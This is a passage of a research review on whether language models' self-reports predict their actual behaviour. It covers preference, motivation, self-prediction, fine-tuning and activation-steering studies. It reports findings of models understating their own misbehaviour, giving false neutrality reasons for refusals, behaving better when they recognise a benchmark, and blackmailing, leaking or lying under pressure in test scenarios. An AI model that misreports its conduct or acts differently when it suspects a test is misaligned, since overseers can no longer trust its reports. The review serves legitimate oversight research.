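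Song, Choi and colleagues asked models to adopt demographic personas, such as an older or a left-wing person. The models' questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the same direction as real group differences in a European survey. The probabilities they assigned to the prepared answers also shifted, but those shifts did not resemble the survey differences overall. A company that tests a customised chatbot with a questionnaire could therefore find the personality it asked for even if the chatbot doesn't behave that way.

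### Advice, refusals and effort

The closest agreement comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study asked five leading models, which it does not name, to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and choose which "has the most positive impact on the world". This main measure is not strictly a self-report, because a model can answer from information about the recipients alone. The study calls the resulting rankings preferences and tests whether they predict behaviour in separate conversations.

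The impact rankings carried over almost perfectly to advice. When a simulated user had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to, the recommendations correlated with the impact rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. Asking which recipient has more impact is nearly the same as asking which one to give to, since impact is an obvious reason to donate. In another version, the user wanted to divide $100,000 and asked for more money to go to "more useful" recipients. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

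Refusals are more informative, because the models had not been asked about refusing or anything like it. When Slama and colleagues removed the wording they normally used to get an answer, the models often declined to advise, and did so more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low (correlations from 0.57 to 0.83).

The reasons the models gave for refusing are the closest thing to a self-report in the study, and they were not always accurate. Three models cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals involving their lowest-ranked recipients but in only 1–2% of those involving their highest-ranked ones, so they were not being neutral.

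The rankings were much less useful for predicting how well a model would do a task. In one test, the user needed the answer to a reading question to win prize money, which they promised to donate to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they had ranked the recipient higher, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relation. On agentic tasks (web searches or cybersecurity puzzles), none of the five models did significantly better for recipients it ranked high. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override any preference once a user needs something done.

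The result for agentic tasks is only weak evidence of no effect, because the researchers could test just ten recipients per model and might have missed small differences. Betley and colleagues did find that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, since a model can give up early on a problem it would have failed anyway.

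### Ratings of motivation and choice of task

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, collected genuine self-reports by asking five models "How motivated are you to do the following task?" and having them answer with a number up to 100. The 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. The ratings were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two attempts. In separate conversations, the researchers offered each model pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it.

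When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. The gap was significant for every model, ranging from 8 points for GPT-4o Mini to 16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had no access to their ratings while choosing, so the earlier answers cannot have primed the choices. Still, the chosen task had the higher rating only 58% of the time on average, although ties may have lowered that figure.

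The researchers stopped each reply as soon as the model had named its choice, so this experiment shows what models choose, but not whether they work harder at the tasks they choose. In a separate experiment, Nahum and colleagues had the models carry out every task. Ratings given beforehand correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work. GPT-4o scored that quality and was also one of the five models tested, so Contreras's warning about machine raters applies. The ratings correlated at 0.18 with answer length, which needs no rater. Some tasks were physical actions that no language model can perform, and low ratings and poor results on those could account for part of both correlations.

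Changing how a task was presented moved the models' ratings and choices in the same direction. When the prompt described one task as futile, the models rated it lower and chose it in only 12.5% of pairs. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the ratings, and the models chose the rewarded task in 81% of pairs. However, prompts meant to motivate the models consistently raised their ratings but improved their work only in some cases.

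A model may rate tasks more accurately than it answers a personality scale because it is judging something described in the prompt. Whatever leads it to rate writing a story above counting to a billion could also lead it to choose the story. Betley and colleagues found a link between stated preferences for leisure activities and supposedly random picks, which fits the same explanation. Whether another model's ratings would predict the choices just as well is a separate question.

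### Conditions and outcomes

Some figures in the table compare different models, while others compare runs, tasks or recipients within one model. A higher correlation in one row than in another therefore does not by itself mean a more accurate self-report. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the statement and the behaviour came from separate conversations.

| Study | What the model was asked about | Behaviour | Compared across | Outcome |
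|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Broad human traits | Psychological tasks | Runs of one model | 24% of links significant, 52% of those in the human direction |
| Song, Choi and colleagues | Human values and traits | Probability of prepared answers | Values or traits within one model | Average correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Contreras | Habits of language models | Human ratings of replies | 25 models | 0.09 on average, 0.40 for verbosity |
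| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Its tendencies when giving advice | Advice in matching scenarios | 25 models | Self-ratings often failed to predict rankings |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | The specific act, in the same conversation | Four tasks | Runs of one model | 0.22 to 0.67, but −0.59 for implicit bias |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | The specific act, in a separate conversation | Four tasks | Runs of one model | 0.53 for honesty, −0.07 for yielding, 0.12 for the card game, −0.66 for implicit bias |
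| Slama and colleagues | Impact of recipients (not a self-report) | Choosing a recipient for a user | Recipients | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Slama and colleagues | Impact of recipients (not a self-report) | Refusing to advise | Recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Slama and colleagues | Impact of recipients (not a self-report) | Accuracy on reading questions | Recipients | −0.24 to 0.64, with very small differences in accuracy |
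| Slama and colleagues | Impact of recipients (not a self-report) | Success on agentic tasks | Recipients | No effect found, but the test could miss small ones |
| Nahum and colleagues | Motivation for a task | Choice between two tasks | Pairs of tasks | Chosen task rated 12 points higher on average |

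## Whether a report is about the model that gives it

A model's ratings of tasks can predict its own choices even if the ratings contain nothing specific to that model. Most chatbots would probably choose writing a story over counting to a billion, so a model that rated tasks by what chatbots in general would choose would often be right about itself. The same could happen in the pushback test. If every model gives in more often on law questions than on arithmetic, a model that reports a higher rate for law is right, but the same report from any other model would be equally true of the first model.

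Information in a report is self-specific if it fits the reporting model better than it fits other models. A report can be accurate and useful without self-specific information, but a description of the typical assistant is wrong about a model wherever that model is unusual. A customer choosing between two models therefore needs self-specific information, and so does a developer looking for a fault that only the newest model has.

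### Four comparisons that need no internal access

Researchers with black-box access can look for self-specific information in four ways:

- They can replace "you" in the question with "a capable AI assistant". If the answers predict the model's behaviour just as well, asking about the model itself added nothing.
- They can ask other models about themselves and see whether those answers predict the behaviour of the model under test.
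- They can predict a model's rates from the measured rates of other models, without asking anyone anything.
- They can compare one model's answers with the behaviour of every model. Self-knowledge should fit the answering model best.

A weakness of the generic question is that a model asked about AI assistants might base its answers on its own habits. Comparing those answers with every model's behaviour would reveal this, because they would fit its own behaviour best. The average of many models' answers can be more accurate than a single model's answer without containing better information, because errors peculiar to one model cancel out.

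The behaviour of other models also shows how much there is to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that could be specific to it as

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.90, the other models account for 64% of the variation that the test can reliably measure, which leaves 36%. For accuracy on exam questions, they found only about 4% left, because models find the same subjects hard, so no model could demonstrate much self-knowledge there. For breaking company policy at the airline help desk, about 97% was left.

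### Models that predict their next answer

The best-known evidence for self-specific knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether it would favour the more profitable option. They checked the prediction by running the prompt in a separate conversation. Without further training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour.

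Any model could learn something from those examples, so they also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted them correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

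In another experiment, they changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Predictions based on a memorised description of its earlier behaviour would have matched the old behaviour more often.

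Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of its continuation, a model could internally work out "Fuji" and then report "u". An outsider cannot do this, so the information is specific to the model. But the model only has to produce an answer and inspect it, which requires no knowledge of its own habits. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to work out internally before replying.

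The advantage disappeared for sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would switch answers after a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Similarity between models could also explain the self-prediction advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers who made this argument found no extra benefit from being the same model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a consistent result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge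 model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 70, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77. Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, but on this task a closely related model did just as well.

More recent comparisons are mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy each explanation delivered. A model's own explanation delivered 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 family, the figures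 were 35.9% and 31.7%. The advantage appeared in all five model families, but an unrelated model could supply most of the useful information.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change that behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the function's parameters. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's reactions to edits as well as its own.

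### Habits and preferences instilled by training

Researchers can also give a model a new habit and ask about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Jan Betley and others (2025). Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, and the models then described themselves accordingly, though the training examples contained no such descriptions.

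The fine-tuning may simply have taught the models both to take risks and to call themselves risk-takers. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes this more plausible. Its experiments produced the effect with a very small addition to the weights, and then reproduced it by adding a single fixed set of numbers to the activations. One simple internal change could therefore shift both the choices and the self-description, without the model examining its choices. The report would still be true of the fine-tuned model and false of the original, so a report can be self-specific without coming from introspection.

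Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each of them random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. The shopper always chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x is the amount of an attribute and w is its weight. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, and separately asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

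The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models gave these reports in separate conversations, so they could not look back at their choices. They also could not infer the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models, which had not seen the choices, produced correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

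Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people (about 0.80). Reports also improved for 100 new shoppers whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But common sense could help with these new shoppers, so another model might have guessed the weights just as well.

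Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test for introspection. The first round of training may have stored a fact about each shopper, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model then used both to choose and to report. That would be enough to make the reports accurate, as in the Spider-Man account of self-reports, but only for habits that a stored fact covers.

### Nine tests with and without the self

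Blandfort and Pawar studied habits that models already had, and used all four comparisons. They measured behaviour in nine tests on what they counted as twelve models: six small or mid-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with reasoning on and off. They used some of the conditions to choose the wording of their questions and calculated the final results on the rest.

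When models were given only a description of the situation, their self-reports correlated with their behaviour at +0.04. This is partly because many models answered 0% throughout, which Blandfort and Pawar score as a correlation of zero. Answers to the same question about AI agents in general correlated more strongly with behaviour, at +0.16. In the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% both for itself and for a capable AI assistant.

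The models did better when they saw the exact test questions and predicted the outcome for each one. The table compares those predictions with the alternatives. All figures are average correlations with the tested model's measured rates.

| Behaviour tested | Conditions scored | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about a generic agent | Other models' answers about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
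|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | 33 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 10 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 23 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | 23 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer for more points | 23 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Breaking airline policy | 7 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
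| Passing an airline customer to a human | 7 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | 24 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| All nine tests | | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

Asking about a generic agent worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The generic question did better by 0.03, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.03 to +0.10). Other models' answers, at +0.35, predicted a model better than its own answers did, though averaging may explain some of that advantage.

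Comparing individual models' answers avoids the averaging problem. Among answers that varied, a model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. We would expect this advantage of 0.02 from a model describing AI assistants in general. The advantage had seemed larger for tool misuse (+0.21) and exam accuracy (+0.17) on the conditions used to choose the wording, but it fell to −0.11 and +0.03 on the final conditions.

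The generic version still described the situation to the model as "you", which could have led it to think about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the description in the third person and again asked the six smaller models about both subjects. With the exact questions shown, the correlations were +0.37 for "you" and +0.38 for a generic assistant.

They also gave each model a record of its own measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, which produced a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28. To check whether the analyst was simply better at reading records, they had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The models predicted about equally well from both (+0.24 and +0.25). The useful information was in the record, and models had no advantage in reading their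 own.

A model's answers could still contain some information specific to that model. After controlling for what other models' behaviour could predict, a model's answers about the exact questions had a partial correlation of +0.12 with its behaviour. For pushback, it was +0.21, with an interval of +0.06 to +0.35. The remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge, or from good judgement about which questions assistants handle badly, beyond what the other models' average rates captured.

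Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the correlation for self-reports was only 0.02 higher in the three leading models than in the smaller ones. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### A shift in the flattering direction

Models did report different rates for themselves than for a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description reported rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves (interval 11 to 19). When they were shown the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given only a description placed themselves 7 points above the generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

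The two questions seem to prompt different kinds of answer. When asked "Would you?", the model often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and predicted exactly zero. When asked the generic question, it more often estimated how frequently assistants fail. In 27% of paired predictions, the model gave zero for itself and a higher number for the generic agent, while the reverse happened in 3%. This fits the idea that a model may answer a question about frequency as if asked what it ought to do.

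A less flattering answer can be less accurate. When models had only a description of the test that rewarded wrong answers, their self-reports were on average 2 points too low, while their answers about a generic agent were 31 points too high. Over all nine tests, the generic question reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7. But its mean absolute error was 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports, because it replaced understatements with overstatements. A developer could use the generic question to reduce the bias towards flattering answers, but should not expect its individual estimates to be more accurate.

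### Training a model on its own record

If models lack information about their own rates, a developer could try to supply it by training. But the same weights produce both the self-report and the behaviour, so training the report can also change the behaviour. Suppose a model gives in on 25% of chemistry questions and its developer trains it to say so. If the training also lowers the real rate to 15%, the model's report is accurate only for the model as it was before training. The developer can measure again and retrain, but the behaviour may change again. Training succeeds only when it reaches a fixed point, where the model reports the rate that it still has after the training.

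Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict how they answer various families of yes-or-no questions. All four became much better at this, but their behaviour changed by very different amounts. Google's Gemma-4-31B barely changed and came close to a fixed point in one round. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much, and the researchers conclude that the trained model partly describes itself as it was before training.

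Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by making it behave more like other models. After the fine-tuning, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour in the demographic bias test rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's, which doesn't depend on Llama's self-reports, also rose by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 might be specific to Llama's reports about itself. For Gemma the remainder was larger, at 0.29, but neither model improved consistently across the other tests.

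Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to keep reports closer to current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a cue, such as a hint about the answer, would change its response. The training answers came from its behaviour before training, and a penalty reduced, but did not eliminate, drift in its ordinary responses. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Training a model on records of its old behaviour can therefore teach it to describe its present behaviour, at least for its response to a particular prompt.

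### Predicting one answer and knowing a tendency

That restriction to a particular prompt matters because a model could predict a single response by simulating it. To find how often it gives in when users object to its answers to chemistry questions, it would have to simulate many conversations, including the objections, and count those in which it gave in.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training models to predict single answers also makes them better at describing their tendencies. They used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues and obtained similar gains. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the models did not get much better at describing their tendencies. The average correlation between self-reported and measured rates went from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

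Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the network represents its next answer while processing a prompt, so training only has to connect the report to that representation. A rate over many situations may not be represented anywhere while the model processes one question. Training would then have to store the rate as a separate fact for each kind of situation, which would explain why the gains did not spread. Testing this hypothesis directly would require access to a model's activations, to see whether they contain the model's own rates.

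### Few conditions and wide intervals

Each correlation in the table uses 7 to 33 conditions per model. With seven conditions, a correlation of +0.11 for one model has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to +0.80. Averaging over models narrows the interval, but the models all faced the same conditions, and three of them appear twice with different reasoning settings. The published intervals treat every pairing of model and test as a separate observation, so they may be too narrow. The problem is worst for breaking airline policy, which has the most model-specific behaviour to detect and only seven conditions.

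The tests involving tools and long conversations also gave models less information. The "exact questions" in those tests included only the opening situation, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of predicting 40 steps ahead. The researchers could not tell whether models behaved differently because they recognised a public test. Nine of the 13 outcomes the researchers had specified before the final evaluation held as stated, one held partly and three failed, including a tight upper limit on any improvement with scale.

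They also had to leave out nine pairings of model and test in which the model never misbehaved, because a correlation needs variation. On the tool-misuse test, every model denied it would misuse a tool. GPT-5.5 with either reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on never misused one in the scored conditions, so their denials were correct. Leaving out such cases makes self-reports look less accurate than they were. But because every model gave the same denial, it doesn't help tell the safe models from the others.

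## What can cause a mismatch and what outside observation cannot settle

Suppose a model predicts that it will never abandon a correct chemistry answer, but in a test it abandons 25% of its correct answers. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the prediction or the test is at fault, so a researcher has to check each possible cause.

### From the researcher's question to the score

Blandfort and Pawar divide the comparison into eight links. One covers assumptions behind the whole comparison, five lead from what the researcher wants to know to a predicted rate, and two lead from the model's tendency to a measured rate.

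| Link | How it could fail in the pushback test | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumptions | Answering the question changes how the model then treats the user | Ask and test in separate conversations, in the same configuration |
| Wording | The question is about "changing your mind", but the test counts only correct answers | Describe the test procedure in full |
| Understanding | The model thinks of users who offer good arguments | Show it the exact questions |
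| Access | The model has no information about its own rate | See whether its answers fit other models just as well |
| Reporting | The model has the information but gives a more flattering number | Let it answer deniably |
| The researcher's inference | The researcher applies a forecast about chemistry to law | Fix the method on some subjects and score it on others |
| Influences on behaviour | The model holds firm because it recognises an exam | Add or remove signs of a test |
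| Scoring | Sixteen trials are too few | Calculate the noise ceiling |

Blandfort and Pawar argue that no other link exists. The prediction and the score have only the model's tendency in common, so if they differ, information was lost at one of these eight points. They concede that they may have overlooked an assumption, and that each link can fail in more ways than anyone has listed. When they compared their scheme with a standard account of how people answer surveys, they added one kind of failure, in which the model retrieves the right information but combines it badly. Two failures can also cancel out, so agreement does not prove that every link worked.

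The easiest way to check for random variation is to repeat the question. In one study, the answers had a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation explains little of the models' poor forecasts.

Showing a model the exact questions before it forecasts its own behaviour tests at once whether wording, the model's understanding or the researcher's inference caused the mismatch. The forecasts improved but were still only moderately accurate. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that, on short tests such as pushback, the remaining failure lies in what the model can access about itself or in how it reports it. They do not extend this conclusion to the long agent tasks.

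Giving models a full description of the procedure, without the questions, did not improve their forecasts. In the test that offers more points for a wrong answer, the description made some forecasts much worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% once it was told explicitly that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

That looks like a reporting problem, which deniable answers are meant to solve. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed the list experiment from survey research. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports how many it would engage in, but not which ones. If the average count is 2.0 for a list of harmless items and 2.25 after the researcher adds "drop a correct answer when a user objects", the estimated rate for that item is 25%. Across six models and four tests, including pushback, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (interval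 −0.09 to +0.10). This is evidence against the idea that the models know their rates and hold back only when an answer would reveal those rates, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of holding back that also affects the counts.

Rewording the question sometimes ended the denial. A prompt that used slang and reassured the model that models do this all the time led Llama 4 Maverick to report some tool misuse, and its forecasts then correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same prompt did not work on other models. In the pushback test, informal wording got Llama-3.3-70B to stop answering 0%, but it then gave nearly the same rate for every subject. A few models consistently rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave in most, so their answers were informative but misleading if taken at face value.

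Separate conversations prevent the priming that made models act out the answers they had just given, but the question can still change the state that the model is reporting on. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in eight small and mid-sized open-weight models. They used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a state from a model's activations, to measure four mood-like states, such as happiness and interest, during ordinary conversations. Asking the model to rate one of these states shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. Asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

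The ratings matched the model's state after the question more closely than its state before it. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading taken afterwards explained 13.6%. These states are not values, but a researcher who asks a model what state it was in when it gave in to a user may get an answer about a state that the question has changed.

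### Stock answers learned in training

A developer can train a model to give a fixed answer about itself, and the model may then give that answer however it behaves. Denials of having preferences are a likely example. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model first had to name a writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment". The model denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations. After writing the piece, it filled in a survey about what the activity had been like. It denied having such experiences in 18.0% of conversations.

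Denial rates varied widely around these averages. Most models rarely denied anything, but the Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82–95% of conversations at both stages. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time at the first stage but gave a denial 85% of the time in the survey, so the format of the question also affected the rate. DeTure, who campaigns against such denials, attributes them to training and calls them misrepresentation. However, the study does not compare differently trained versions of one model, and a stock denial could also be true.

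In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, compared public Claude models with unreleased versions that had the same pre-training but different post-training, designed to minimise refusals. He asked them whether they detected a "thought" that researchers had inserted. When nobody had inserted one, the public models made no false claims in 100 trials, while some of the unreleased versions often claimed to detect something. Some older public models were also reluctant to take part, and their less reluctant unreleased counterparts did better at the task. Post-training can therefore lead a model to make false claims about itself or make it reluctant to report on itself.

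In the pushback test, an answer of 0% every time suggests a stock answer, but it would also be correct for a model that never gives in. A better check is to change the behaviour and ask again, as Betley's team did with risk-taking. If fine-tuning on examples of giving in raises the model's real rate to 50% and its answer is still 0%, the answer does not depend on the rate.

### When the model suspects a test

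Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut far less often when one line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. An effect like this can create a mismatch between self-report and behaviour or hide one. Suppose a model gives in to 25% of ordinary users but only 5% of the time when it recognises a test. A forecast of 25% would be accurate for ordinary use but look too high in the test, while a forecast of 5% would match the test result but be too low for ordinary use.

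None of Blandfort and Pawar's controls can detect whether a model has recognised a test. The forbidden tools in their agent tests were conspicuous, so the leading models that never misbehaved there may be well behaved everywhere or may have recognised the set-up. The pushback test has a similar weakness because it uses published exam questions.

Researchers can get partial evidence by adding or removing a sign that the task is a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the sign matters. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the sign or identified the test from something else. Records of ordinary use can also help, but researchers can't control what the users ask.

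Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to suspicion. The language model that wrote new versions of Blandfort and Pawar's scenarios was sometimes given the originals. For scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, it then copied the email-inbox format but usually left out the pressure that had led to the harmful act. The tested models behaved well in nearly all the new versions of the scenarios about letting someone die, although their rates of harmful behaviour in the originals had reached 85%. A low rate in a realistic-looking copy is therefore not enough to show that a model recognised it as a test.

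### When there is no single tendency

A model asked "How often do you give in to users?" may not have a single tendency to report. Suppose it gives in to 5% of users who express mild doubt and 45% of users who confidently state a wrong answer. A forecast of 25% would be correct for an even mixture of the two groups but wrong for either group alone.

Huang and Zhang's results on different kinds of pushback suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In such cases, the mismatch need not come from ignorance or a false report, because the question has no single right answer until the researcher specifies the kind of user.

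A researcher can find this out by measuring behaviour in several contexts and checking whether the rates rise and fall together across models or versions. If they do, one broad question may be enough; otherwise each context needs its own question, and a general self-report loses most of its practical appeal.

### Three explanations for one transcript

Return to the model that forecasts 0% and gives in 25% of the time. Assume that the researcher has ruled out problems with the wording, the model's understanding, the inference and the test. Three explanations are still possible:

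- Invention. The model has no information about its rate and produces a number that sounds plausible.
- A sincere but second-hand self-description. The model answers from what its training text contains about AI assistants in general. "Sincere" means only that nothing in the network points to a different answer.
- A consistent false report. The network contains information about the real rate, but something else in it, such as a trained habit or a goal, leads to the answer 0%.

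All three can produce identical transcripts. Asking again doesn't distinguish them, because each can give 0% every time. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help either, because any of the three could produce the same explanation.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper, proves a more general version of this limit. Suppose a model's answers depend on some internal state, and it answers one prompt with "0%" in 70% of replies and "5%" in the other 30%. A second process does not use that state. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "0%" if the number is below 0.7 and "5%" otherwise. With suitable thresholds for every possible prompt, the second process gives every answer exactly as often as the first, so no series of questions can distinguish them. To tell them apart, somebody would have to change the internal state while keeping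 the prompt the same, which would alter the first model's answers but not the second process's.

The proof shows that an alternative explanation always exists, not that it is likely. No real network could store separate thresholds for every prompt. If a model kept giving accurate answers that nobody could have guessed from general knowledge, the second process would become hard to believe. Black-box evidence can therefore make one explanation more plausible than another, but it can't completely rule out the others. Blandfort and Pawar recommend describing a failure only as precisely as the evidence allows. For the 0% forecast, that means concluding that access or reporting failed, not that the model lied.

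The same paper includes an experiment on how far a prompt can influence a model's report when the fact being reported stays fixed. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to predict how they would answer if researchers strengthened an internal pattern for an emotion such as joy. When the prompt contained example answers produced under a different emotion, such as anger, all three models' reports shifted towards that emotion. The shifts were small, at most about 14% of the possible range.

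### Moving reports and risk-taking separately

Researchers with internal access can make the change that the proof requires. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues did this with activation steering in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026). They ran a model on contrasting inputs, such as descriptions of a risk-taker and of a cautious person, and subtracted the average activations for one from those for the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activations during other tasks.

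They added each direction while the model answered questionnaires about personality and risk, and separately while it played two games. One was the card game from the group's earlier work. In the other, the player inflates a balloon, and each pump earns more but may burst it. They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table counts the combinations of direction, model and game or questionnaire in which adding the direction had a clearly larger effect than adding random directions.

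| Source of the direction | Changed risk-taking in the games | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people's traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Directions built from trait descriptions changed how much of a risk-taker a model said it was, but did not reliably change how it played. Directions built from its own choices changed its play without reliably changing its self-description. Instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on play came from simple shortcuts, such as preferring larger numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed these shortcuts, only 32% of that effect remained.

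They also combined a direction that changed the models' reports with one that changed their play. When the two directions were aligned, reported and actual risk-taking changed together in 91% of cases. When one was reversed, reports and behaviour changed in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the weights could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

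These results count against the idea that one internal setting controls both what the models report about risk and how they play, but they don't show that the two have nothing in common. The effects shrank much more when the researchers removed a set of directions throughout the network than when they removed it only from the steering direction. This suggests that reporting and playing share some later processing, though that may only be the processing a model needs to produce any answer.

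The study also bears on whether "risk-taking" is a single tendency. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. People's risk-taking also varies between areas of life, though studies find a general component. The models are small, each game score reflects a single decision, and the researchers read the results from the probabilities of possible answers. Larger models working as agents could be organised differently.

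### Can a model notice an altered activation?

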